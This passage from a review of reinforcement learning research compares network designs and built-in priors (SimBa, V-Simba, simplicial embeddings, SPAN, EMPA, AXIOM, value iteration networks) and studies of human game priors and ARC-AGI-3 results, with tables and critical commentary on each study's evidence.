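The main test covered 51 continuous-control tasks in which the agent received sensor readings. BRO is a version of SAC with a larger critic, extra exploration and periodic network resets. TD-MPC2 plans with a learned world model. The table gives success rates for MyoSuite and mean returns for the other benchmarks. HumanoidBench scores are relative to each task's target.

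| Benchmark | Tasks | Steps | Plain SAC | SAC with SimBa | BRO | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite, easy and medium | 20 | 500,000 | 679 | 823 | 834 | 836 |
| Control Suite, hard | 7 | 1 million | 136 | 706 | 693 | 491 |
| MyoSuite (muscle-driven hand) | 10 | 1 million | 61% | 74% | 71% | 65% |
| HumanoidBench | 14 | 2 million | 402 | 736 | 623 | 788 |

With SimBa, a basic algorithm matched much more elaborate ones, usually using less computation. TD-MPC2 did better on HumanoidBench but needed 2.5 times as much computing time. The results are averages over ten seeds for SimBa, five for plain SAC and three for TD-MPC2.

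SimBa improved on plain SAC most for robots with many sensor readings. For the simulated dog, which has 223, it raised the walking score from 38 to 917. On one version of the cart-pole task, which has only five, SimBa scored 941 and plain SAC scored 1,000.

SimBa also helped other algorithms. On the hard Control Suite tasks, it added 480 points to DDPG and 170 to TD-MPC2. With PPO, it sped up learning in Craftax, an open-ended survival game, over 1 billion steps. It helped METRA, a method that explores without reward, cover more ground with a humanoid.

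Part of the gain comes from making larger networks usable. On three humanoid tasks, plain SAC got worse as its networks grew from 0.1 to 17 million weights, while SAC with SimBa kept improving. Most of that improvement comes from enlarging the critic. On the hard tasks, widening SimBa's critic from 64 to 1,024 units raised the return from 303 to 722, but widening the actor tended to lower it.

### From joint readings to camera images

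Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *V-Simba*, adapted SimBa to agents that receive only camera images. They write that the original lacks a suitable inductive bias for visual data, so V-Simba puts convolutions back in. It shrinks the image early to save computation and normalises the features throughout.

Layer normalisation can gradually stall learning. It cancels any change in the scale of a layer's weights, so doubling them leaves the output the same but halves the gradient used to adjust them, and weights tend to grow during training. V-Simba counters this with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. It also rescales rewards and has the critic predict probabilities for 101 ranges of return instead of a single number.

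Kim and colleagues tested V-Simba on 29 tasks with five seeds and the same settings for every task. Like its main baseline, DrQ-v2, V-Simba trains on randomly shifted images. It clearly outperformed DrQ-v2 with fewer weights (5.0 million against 7.2 million) and slightly less training time. On the Control Suite, it performed about as well as MR.Q, one of the strongest rivals. It solved or nearly solved all three sparse-reward tasks with a robot hand within 1 million frames, and no other method solved the hammering task. V-Simba only partly solved the hard Control Suite tasks, and agents with direct sensor readings still do better.

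These gains don't come from the network's layout alone, because the new critic and the reward scaling change how the agent learns values. Kim and colleagues also removed the components one at a time:

| Version of V-Simba | Average score over 29 tasks |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.549 ± 0.060 |
| No residual connections | 0.526 ± 0.081 |
| No reward scaling | 0.519 ± 0.080 |
| Ordinary critic | 0.504 ± 0.079 |
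| No normalisation layers | 0.492 ± 0.081 |
| No weight decay | 0.492 ± 0.080 |

Removing any of the components lowered the average, but with three seeds all the ranges overlap. The results are therefore better evidence for using the components together than for ranking them by importance.

### Simplicial embeddings

Another way to limit features is to make them compete. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor—Critic Agents*, divide a layer's features z into L groups of V numbers and apply a softmax within each group:

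$$\tilde z_{\ell,v}=\frac{e^{z_{\ell,v}/\tau}}{\sum_{v'}e^{z_{\ell,v'}/\tau}}$$

The numbers in each group are then positive and sum to 1, so they lie on a geometric shape called a simplex. With temperature τ = 1, the group (2, 1, 0) becomes about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). With τ = 0.5 it becomes about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02), so a lower temperature brings the group closer to selecting a single feature. No feature can exceed 1, however large the original numbers become, and the features in a group cannot all shrink to zero. The layer needs no extra training objective and almost no extra computation.

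Obando-Ceron and colleagues added the layer to FastTD3, which learns quickly by running many simulations in parallel but uses many steps. On five humanoid tasks with six seeds, the layer sped up learning and raised final returns, and it helped more in the actor than in the critic. It also improved FastSAC and a version of FastTD3 that already used SimBa's successor, so the benefits of the two designs at least partly add up. With three seeds, the layer improved PPO's results on 28 Atari games. The paper reports the gains as learning curves, so it is hard to state how many steps the layer saved.

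The layer improved PQN's results on a few games but not overall. Like DQN and BBF, PQN learns values without a separate actor, so the PPO result is weak evidence that the layer would help the leading Atari agents.

### Networks built from smooth pieces

Mostakim, Batley and Saha (2026), in *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications*, make a more specific assumption, that nearby states have similar values and call for similar actions. Their network, SPAN, first mixes the inputs and squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. It then computes

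$$f(x)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{M}W_j\prod_{p=1}^{d}g_{jp}(x_p)$$

Each g is a smooth curve of one input, built from short overlapping bumps called B-splines. SPAN multiplies one curve per input and adds up M such products. With 17 inputs and eight bumps per input, a full grid would need 8¹⁷ numbers, or about 2 quadrillion, while M = 20 products need only 2,720 numbers for their curves.

Each bump covers a short stretch, but Mostakim and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that an update in one region leaves distant regions untouched. A bump near 0.2 in the first input affects every state whose first input is near 0.2, whatever its other inputs are. An update can also change the mixing layer, which affects all states.

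On seven tasks, with 20 seeds and tight limits on the number of weights, SPAN had an interquartile mean score of 1.014 (95% interval 0.989 to 1.026) and the MLP had 0.766 (0.659 to 0.861). A score of 1 is expert level.

| Task and share of expert score | SPAN: steps (runs that got there) | MLP: steps (runs that got there) |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, 50% | 283,000 (100%) | 476,000 (100%) |
| HalfCheetah, 75% | 245,000 (100%) | 485,000 (100%) |
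| Hopper, 50% | 475,000 (90%) | 715,000 (10%) |
| Walker2d, 50% | 625,000 (55%) | never |

The saving is around 40 to 50% in the first two tasks, where every run succeeded. In the other two, the MLP mostly failed, perhaps more because its size was limited than because it lacked splines. SPAN's steps took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long. The experiments had no baseline with normalisation or residual connections, so they can't show whether splines would improve a design like SimBa.

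### A better assumption or steadier training

A network design could save data by steering the agent towards the right kind of function, or by keeping training from breaking down. Training is more likely to break down in reinforcement learning than in most machine learning, because the agent computes its learning targets from its own changing estimates.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues isolated this problem with an image-classification task that involved no agent. An ordinary network trained smoothly when the labels were fixed. When the researchers reshuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, more of the network's units became dormant, meaning they hardly responded to any input, and its features became less varied. Simplicial embeddings reduced both effects. Since only the labels changed, this is good evidence that the embeddings protect a network against moving targets, but it doesn't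 show how much of the gain in the control tasks comes from that protection.

Lee and colleagues compared 12 networks of about 4.5 million weights each on the hard Control Suite tasks for SimBa. The full SimBa design beat an MLP of equal size by 550 points, so size alone can't explain the gain. Residual connections alone improved the MLP by 50 points, and layer normalisation alone improved it by 150. The correlation between simplicity score and return was 0.54 across all 12 networks and 0.79 among those with input normalisation.

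The correlation is suggestive, but eight of the 12 networks were variants of SimBa, and each component could raise both the return and the simplicity score for unrelated reasons. Input normalisation also does not fit the pattern, since removing it reduced the return considerably but raised the simplicity score. Lee and colleagues suspect that the score does not capture the benefit of normalisation because the test inputs are evenly spread, unlike a robot's readings.

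Stability measures don't fully explain the returns either. SimBa kept far more of its units active than an MLP did, but removing any one of its components lowered the return without making the stability measures much worse. In Kim and colleagues' comparison on a dog-standing task, MR.Q's network had no more dormant units than V-Simba's but earned less reward. Sharpness, which describes how steeply the error rises when the weights change slightly, was the measure that best matched the ranking.

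More updates per step make training harder because the network can overfit its early data. SimBa kept improving as Lee and colleagues raised the number of updates per step from 2 to 16, even without resets, while BRO without resets failed to learn anything useful. This result fits both explanations, since a network biased toward simple functions should also overfit less. Comparing networks with equal simplicity scores but different stability would separate the two explanations, but none of these studies makes that comparison.

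### Replacing hand-tuned parts

General-purpose networks can still depend on settings hand-tuned for one benchmark. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) replaced several such settings in an Atari agent with parts that adapt during training.

| Hand-tuned part | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Clip every reward to between −1 and 1 | Rescale values using the running mean and spread of returns |
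| Fixed discount factor | Adjust it during training to improve undiscounted reward |
| Repeat each action a fixed number of times | Let the policy choose how long to repeat it |
| Shrink the screen, remove colour and stack four frames | Full-colour screen and a network with memory |

Each hand-tuned part makes Atari easier but can be harmful elsewhere. For example, clipping rewards makes a reward of 100 points count the same as a reward of 1. In a chain of nine states, an agent with a fixed discount factor learned best when the factor was between 0.5 and 0.9, and did poorly at 0.95. An adaptive agent that started at 0.95 lowered the factor on its own and matched the best fixed setting.

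On 57 Atari games, the adaptive agent remained competitive, although some replacements reduced performance. Hessel and colleagues then tested it and the agent with Atari settings on 28 continuous-control tasks without further tuning. The adaptive agent did much better than the one with Atari settings, and also better than a similar agent that other researchers had tuned for those tasks.

The experiment is strong evidence against hand-tuned settings but weaker evidence against architectural priors. The replacements changed the agent's objective and inputs, and the adaptive Atari agent still used convolutions. A mirror symmetry or a body graph can also match a task exactly, whereas clipping the reward usually distorts the task.

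### Computing power and scarce experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the broader case against built-in knowledge in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that building in human knowledge helps at first but can limit later progress, and that as computation gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it eventually overtake methods based on such knowledge. Hessel and colleagues give AlphaZero as an example. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, relied on human games and features specific to Go. AlphaZero used neither, played Go better, and also learned chess and shogi.

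Lee and colleagues present SimBa as consistent with Sutton's view because it is general and improves with size. But residual connections and normalisation are also inductive biases, and V-Simba needed convolutions to handle images. These designs support using weak, widely applicable priors instead of specialised ones, but they don't support removing priors altogether.

AlphaZero could also generate as many games as its computers allowed. The robot that learned to grasp without simulation had to move a real arm, and faster processors would hardly have shortened the time that took. Mostakim and colleagues give the example of cooling a data centre, where one training episode is a full year and every poor decision wastes energy. In their simulation of this task, SPAN used less energy than an MLP in nine months of the year.

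Obando-Ceron and colleagues dispute the common reply that agents can practise in fast simulators instead. They argue that policies from data-hungry training often transfer poorly to real machines, and that large-scale simulation takes a lot of computation and energy. Detailed simulators are also slow, so each step takes longer to simulate as tasks become more realistic.

SimBa's gains from extra updates show that computation can replace some experience. But a correct symmetry lets the agent predict what happens in situations it has never met, which more updates can't do. The argument for specialised priors is therefore strongest when environment steps are hard to collect and the designer knows that the built-in assumption holds.

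### How far general designs have come

In continuous control from sensor readings, general designs now perform nearly as well as more elaborate methods. SAC with SimBa matches or beats agents with world models on most of the benchmarks above. The gap is wider with camera images, where V-Simba averages 467 out of 1,000 on 18 Control Suite tasks.

On Atari 100k, BBF and the controlled-bootstrapping agent of 2026 both have an IQM slightly above the human reference. BBF uses a large residual convolutional network with no built-in objects or mirror symmetry, so an object prior isn't necessary for human-level average scores on so little data. ORBiT was given the objects and reached a similar level with a hundred times as many steps. The two tests used different games and learning algorithms, so the difference in steps doesn't measure the value of either network.

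It is unclear how much of BBF's result comes from its network. Kim and colleagues point out that BBF and similar agents introduced new networks together with complex changes to the algorithm. In Feigenbaum and colleagues' tests, simply widening BBF's network lowered its IQM, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

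## Studies of human players and of agents given human assumptions

BBF needs two hours of play on each Atari game to reach average human scores, while a person picks up the basics in minutes. People come to a new game expecting the screen to show objects, ladders to be climbable, and things that look alike to act alike. Researchers have measured how much these expectations help by hiding the cues people rely on, and have built agents that start with some of the same expectations.

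### Hiding what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, designed a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door for the only reward. They then made versions that kept players from using one or more kinds of prior knowledge but had the same underlying structure and shortest route. For each version they recruited 120 people online, who could play only once, for up to 30 minutes, and were not told the goal.

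| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
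| Objects are plain blocks among dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

Rotating the screen so that gravity pulled sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about 3 minutes. So many people quit the hardest version that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average may therefore understate its difficulty.

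The plain blocks hide what each object is (its semantics). In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of 120 did. Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies, were worse than no pictures.

Dubey and colleagues rank the prior that distinct objects are worth exploring as the most important, followed by the prior that similar things behave alike. Semantics and affordances (which surfaces a player can stand on or climb) come next and are about equally important. Knowing how to operate an object comes last. Infants acquire these kinds of knowledge in roughly the same order.

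The ranking is less certain because some versions hide more than one cue. The dummy blocks hide where the objects are, but the objects' meaning is hidden too because they are also drawn as plain blocks. Hiding meaning alone added 2.5 minutes, and adding the dummies added another 3.4. Disguising the empty space added 2.9 minutes, and making every platform and ladder look different added another 2.9. Counted this way, objects still matter most, but similarity matters no more than affordances.

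### A learning agent on the same changes

The redrawn screens might simply be harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for current agents. The standard algorithm A3C didn't come close to solving even the smaller game in 10 million steps, so they used an agent with an added curiosity reward to encourage exploration.

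In an early comparison, people finished the small game in about 3,000 key presses, and in 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were. The agent took about 4 million actions either way. Hiding semantics, objects or affordances separately also made no significant difference to the agent, but hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of steps it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional layers, which respond the same way to the same texture anywhere on the screen. These averages cover only the five runs that succeeded for each version.

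The experiment is good evidence that people depend on these cues, and the agent's results make it unlikely that visual complexity explains most of the slowdown. But the experiment can't show how much a network would gain from the same knowledge. A person who notices an object also knows that it is worth walking over to and can guess what to do with it. A network that divides the screen into objects still has to learn that they are worth exploring and what to do with them.

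Human assumptions can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### An agent that knows how games work

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent called EMPA that starts with much of this knowledge. It receives a list of objects, their locations and their collisions instead of pixels. It also has a language for specifying how each type of object in a game moves, what happens when two types touch, and which type has to disappear for the player to win or lose. EMPA has 14 kinds of interaction built in, such as destroying, teleporting and collecting. The language can describe over 3.6 × 10³⁷ games with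 ten types of object.

EMPA rates each rulebook θ by how well it explains the states s that followed the actions a:

$$p(\theta\mid s,a)\propto p(s\mid\theta,a)\,p(\theta)$$

All rulebooks start with the same probability p(θ), so their relative probabilities depend only on the observations. Suppose the player touches a blue block and the block vanishes. Rulebooks in which blue blocks are solid walls then become less probable. EMPA assumes that objects of one type always behave alike, so it can learn from this one contact what happens when the player touches any blue block in the game.

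EMPA explores by planning routes that bring together types of objects it hasn't yet seen touch each other. It tries to win by simulating future moves with its best guess at the game's rules, guided by intermediate goals such as getting closer to an object it needs.

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games, made from 27 basic games and their variants, each with four to six levels. They also recruited 300 people, 20 for each game. People saw only coloured blocks, as in Dubey and colleagues' version without semantics, so they couldn't recognise a key or a monster. The measure of learning efficiency was

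$$\kappa=\frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}}\times\frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. One who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less.

EMPA was more efficient than people in about two thirds of the 90 games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs in 79. DDQN, a close relative of DQN, was over 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, did no better than DDQN on average.

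These ratios don't measure the value of any single prior. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, while DDQN and Rainbow were still acting at random, and neither network had EMPA's rule language. Tsividis and colleagues caution against treating the networks as a baseline for EMPA. Knowing the form of the rules wasn't enough for EMPA to play well. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random exploration, or removed parts of its planner, EMPA failed to win a single level in many more games.

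EMPA is also limited to games that fit its language. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) describes it as slow to run and restricted to rules about two objects colliding. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) introduced a successor, TheoryCoder, which has a language model write the rules in Python. Python can express many more kinds of rule.

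### Discovering the rules and using them

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer agents on 12 games of the same kind, using data from 32 people. The agents included EfficientZero, which learns a world model and plans with it, and eight large reasoning models, which are language models trained to reason in writing before they answer. The reasoning models read a text description of the coloured objects and some general hints about grid games, but had no training on the games.

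The researchers compared the number of steps agents and people took to first win a level, scoring the distance between each agent's distribution and the human one on a logarithmic scale where 0 is a perfect match. The reasoning models scored between 0.28 and 0.65, EMPA 0.49, DDQN 3.07 and EfficientZero 3.22. The last two, both deep reinforcement learning agents, needed orders of magnitude more experience. But after its first win, EfficientZero took a median of 40 steps to win the same level again, close to the human figure of 32. Its slowness therefore comes mostly from learning what to do, which is where prior knowledge should help most.

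The reasoning models learned quickly when they succeeded, but they often failed. The best model solved 65% of levels and the worst 11%, compared with 64% for EMPA, 28% for DDQN and 75% for people. People had only 60 seconds per level, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable.

### AXIOM from pixels to plans

EMPA gets its objects and rule language ready-made. AXIOM, the agent in *AXIOM*, has to find objects in the image and learn how they move, with weaker assumptions about what they can do. It has four parts:

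1. It treats each pixel as a colour and a position, and each object as a soft-edged blob with a colour, position, width and height. Each pixel goes to the blob that explains it best.
2. It groups objects of similar colour and shape into types. What it learns about one object then applies to others of that type.
3. It describes motion with a library of simple linear rules that all objects share. A ball moving right might follow x ← x + 2 until it hits a wall, then x ← x − 2. The whole path has a corner in it, but each piece is a straight line.
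4. It learns when to switch between these rules. The choice depends on the object's type and state, the agent's action, and the nearest other object, including how far away it is. AXIOM thus assumes that interactions are sparse, so it doesn't model every pair of objects.

If nothing in one of these parts explains an observation well enough, AXIOM adds a new object, type, motion or interaction. Every 500 frames it tries to merge similar interactions. For example, if it has lost points when a ball hit the bottom of the screen in several places, it can learn that a ball hitting the bottom edge anywhere loses points. It chooses actions by simulating possible futures and favouring those that have high expected reward or would teach it more about interactions.

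AXIOM is evidence that assumptions about objects are useful, but only indirect evidence for building them into a neural network, because it doesn't contain one or use gradient descent.

### AXIOM after 10,000 steps

AXIOM's developers compared it with BBF and DreamerV3 on ten games they designed. The table gives the total reward collected over the first 10,000 steps, with standard deviations over ten runs.

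| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 |
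| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 |

AXIOM scored far higher than the other two agents in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. Its developers write that it did at least as well as the others in every game, but its average score was the lowest of the three in Cross and Drive.

Without merging, the total fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, though it rose in Cross. Removing the reward for learning about interactions raised the average in eight of the ten games, although many differences are small. Exploration loses points early on, and all 10,000 steps count towards the total. Setting the distance at which objects interact by hand, instead of letting AXIOM learn it, raised the average in nine games. This is more evidence that correct knowledge saves data, but someone has to tune the distance for each game.

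The developers also changed the colour or shape of every object halfway through a run of Explode. New shapes hardly affected AXIOM, because it still recognised the object types. New colours made it create new types and relearn how they behaved, so its reward dipped slightly and then recovered. AXIOM could avoid the dip if the developers set it in advance to identify objects by shape alone.

The games suit AXIOM unusually well because its developers designed them around a few single-coloured objects that move along continuous paths and rarely interact, which is almost exactly what AXIOM assumes. The training budget is also only a tenth of that in Atari 100k, and the developers confirmed that BBF and DreamerV3 improve with more training on games where the two agents had seemed to learn nothing. Several of the developers work for VERSES, the company developing and promoting AXIOM. Independent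 tests on games designed by others would be stronger evidence.

### Counting actions on unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, uses human learning speed as its yardstick. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells that require only basic knowledge of objects, geometry, physics and goal-directed behaviour. Players get no instructions and have to discover the goal themselves. For each level, an agent's score is

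$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline, with a cap slightly above human level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

The baseline is the median among people who completed the level on their first try, so "human level" here excludes those who got stuck. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten players finished the easiest public game, but only two of 14 finished the hardest.

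In March 2026, the best large pretrained models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had surpassed the human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average, in a set-up that preserved its private reasoning between moves. Its best score on the semi-private games was 99.9% in that set-up but 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

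A learner can thus match human action counts on unfamiliar games without a network designed around objects or game rules. But these counts measure only how quickly a player learns a new game. They exclude the enormous amount of data used in pretraining and humans' years of earlier experience.

### Adding structure to a pretrained model

Structure can still help pretrained models. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write its theory of each game as a program, check the program against everything it had seen, and use it to search for plans. (This system is different from Schema Networks, an earlier agent that learns rules about objects.) On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with an ordinary coding set-up and 99.2% with Schema, where it completed all 183 levels using 57% of the total actions humans took.

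To test the components, Zeng and colleagues ran another model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten hardest public games. The full system scored 72.9%. It scored 58.8% when the model wrote the theory in prose instead of code, and 52.4% when the model continued with a plan after a failed prediction. The gain therefore came both from writing the theory as code and from testing and using it.

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave a pretrained model hand-written code that finds objects, enclosures and symmetries. In a preliminary test on the first level of one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the screen as a list of numbers. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, 12 when a description of the scene was added, and 6 when it could also write code. People need about 10. Each input was tested in only one trial.

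Across the public games, the benefit of the geometric description was much smaller. Banwait's own agent, which runs an open model on one graphics processor, scored 59.4% without the description and 63.5% with it. On the hidden competition games, it scored 16.53, against 1.21 for an earlier prize winner, but the two agents used different pretrained models, so the difference can't be attributed to perception alone. According to ARC Prize, the team behind the earlier winner had found that hand-crafted tools made its agent worse and that letting the model improvise worked better.

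## Transfer tests that retrain part of a network on a new variant

A small network, like a large pretrained model, can reuse what it learned in one game on another. The designer trains it on the first game, then freezes most of its weights and retrains only a few layers on a variant. The frozen layers and the internal description they work on form a representation shared by both games. The largest saving reported for this approach came from a network with a built-in planner.

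### A planner made of convolutions

Value iteration is a classical planning method. It starts with a value of zero for every state, applies the Bellman equation to all states at once, and repeats this until the values settle. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, noticed that a convolution followed by a maximum can do the same calculation on a grid, where each move leads to a neighbouring cell. For each cell x and action a, their value iteration network (VIN) computes

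$$Q_a(x)=\sum_{\delta}\left(W^{R}_{a,\delta}\,R(x+\delta)+W^{V}_{a,\delta}\,V(x+\delta)\right),\qquad V(x)\leftarrow\max_a Q_a(x)$$

Here R is a map of rewards, V is the map of current values, and δ runs over the cell and its neighbours. Each action has its own filters W, which take the place of the transition probabilities and the discount. The maximum over actions gives a new value map, which goes back into the same convolution.

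In a row of four cells, the last cell is a goal that gives a reward of 1. The filters for "right" have a weight of 1 on the reward of the cell to the right, 0.9 on its value, and 0 everywhere else. The filters for "left" put the same weights on the cell to the left. All values start at 0, and the table keeps the goal's value at 0 because the episode ends there. In the first round, only the cell beside the goal changes. Moving right from it scores 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and moving left scores 0, so its new value is the maximum, 1. In the second round, moving right from the second cell scores 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

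| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After round 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Values spread by one cell per round, so larger grids need more rounds. In their reinforcement learning tests, Tamar and colleagues used 10 rounds on 8 × 8 maps and 20 on 16 × 16 maps. A small convolutional network computes the rewards R from the picture of the map, and training adjusts that network, the filters and the output layer together, so nobody has to supply the rewards or the filters. The output layer receives only the Q-values at the agent's position.

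*Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out that because every cell uses the same filters, the planner treats a move as working the same way everywhere. The filters can't record that a wall blocks one particular move, so the trained network gives obstacles a strongly negative reward instead. If entering the second cell gave a reward of −2, moving right from the first cell would score −2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −1.19, and the planner would avoid that move. This does not always work. In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021), a VIN often stopped moving at a spot where no neighbouring cell had a higher estimated value.

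Tamar and colleagues tested the network on maps it had not seen in training. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

| Map size | Training method | VIN | Plain convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | Copying optimal moves | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| 16 × 16 | Copying optimal moves | 99.3% | 87.6% |
| 28 × 28 | Copying optimal moves | 97.0% | 74.2% |
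| 8 × 8 | Reinforcement learning | 90.9% | 86.9% |
| 16 × 16 | Reinforcement learning | 82.5% | 33.1% |

To test how much sharing weights matters, "Value Iteration Networks" also trained a version with separate weights for each round, again by copying optimal moves on the 16 × 16 maps. This version succeeded 95.6% of the time with all the training data, while the normal VIN reached 98.2% with a fifth of the data. The version with separate weights still beat the plain convolutional network, so the structure of the calculation helps even without shared weights.

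The planner's advantage was smaller on a task that didn't use a grid. Tamar and colleagues had a network search an online encyclopaedia for a given page by following links. Its planner used a small map of the main categories. Starting from the top page, the network completed 1,030 of 2,000 searches, compared with 1,025 for a network without the planner. Starting from random pages, where it may first have to go back up to another category, it completed 346 of 4,000, compared with 304.

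### Games that differ only in their colours

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Transfer and Architectural Priors* (Spector and Belongie, 2018) uses a VIN as the shared part of a game-playing network. The games take place on an 8 × 8 grid of coloured cells. The player receives a reward of +3 for reaching the target, +1 for passing over an attractor, −1 for passing over a repulsor and −3 for leaving the grid. Attractors and repulsors vanish once the player has passed over them. An episode ends when the player reaches the target, leaves the grid or has made 100 moves.

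A program generates variants by assigning eight colours to these roles in different ways, while the rules stay the same. Black always means an empty cell, but red might be the player in one game and a repulsor in the next, and two colours can have the same role.

The network receives the grid as eight channels, one per colour. Two small input layers process each cell separately, and each has one weight per colour. The reward layer turns the cell into a single number for the planner. The attention layer also produces a single number per cell, which later layers use to focus on the area around the player. Everything after these 16 weights receives only the two resulting maps, not the original colours. If green changes from an attractor to a repulsor, changing green's weights in the input layers can therefore be enough to correct the whole plan.

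### Resetting one layer at a time

To see which layers would be easy to relearn, Spector and Belongie first trained the whole network for 100,000 steps on a simpler version of the game with five fixed colours. They then reset one layer to random weights, froze the others and trained again.

| Layer reset | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| Reward layer | 600 |
| Attention layer | About 1,000 |
| Action-attention layer | About 2,000 to reach a reward of 2.5, then slow improvement |
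| Output layer | About 10,000 |
| Planner | No recovery, even after 250,000 |

The paper concludes that the design suits these games because the layers that must change between variants are the quickest to relearn, and the part that is hard to learn can stay frozen. The attention result is weaker evidence than the reward result because the network already scored far above random play with random attention weights.

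Size does not explain the planner's failure, since the output layer has over 1,000 of the network's roughly 1,100 weights and all the other layers together have only about 100. Spector and Belongie suggest that applying the same weights repeatedly makes the result very sensitive to their exact values. But the network learned a working planner from random weights in the original 100,000 steps, when all the layers could adjust to one another. A reset planner has to fit layers already tuned to the old one, which may be harder than learning to plan in the first place.

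### The fifty-fold saving

For the main test, Spector and Belongie trained the whole network on one generated game. They then retrained only the 16 input weights on another game, in which every colour in use had a new meaning. The network reached an average reward of 2 about 50 times faster than the first network had.

The effect is large, but the test was about as favourable as a transfer test can be, because the variants differ only in what the colours mean, and the designers put that knowledge in the layers they retrained. A variant with moving repulsors or one-way cells would require changing the frozen planner, which the reset experiment suggests would be difficult. The theorems on representation transfer cover a different case, in which the features computed from the input stay fixed and the agent relearns the rest.

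The two curves also come from different games, the slow one from the first game and the fast one from the second, which Spector and Belongie describe as harder because it has two repulsor colours. Training a network from scratch on the second game as well would have given a cleaner ratio, and possibly a larger one. They write that the result held for arbitrary pairs of games but show only this pair.

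The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the planner. A plain convolutional network with the same two input layers might transfer well too, since it would also only have to relearn the colours. Spector and Belongie didn't test one, and they didn't try retraining all the weights from their old values. The result is therefore stronger evidence for separating appearance from rules than for building in value iteration.

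The factor of 50 also leaves out the training on the first game. If that takes T steps and each later game takes T/50, the total saving over N games is

$$\frac{NT}{T+(N-1)\,T/50}=\frac{50N}{N+49}$$

| Games | Total saving |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 8.5 times |
| 100 | 34 times |
| No limit | approaches 50 times |

A designer who needs to solve only two games saves about half the steps. The reduction gets close to 50-fold only with many hundreds of variants. A program can easily generate that many, but real applications may not have them.

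### Copying layers between Atari games

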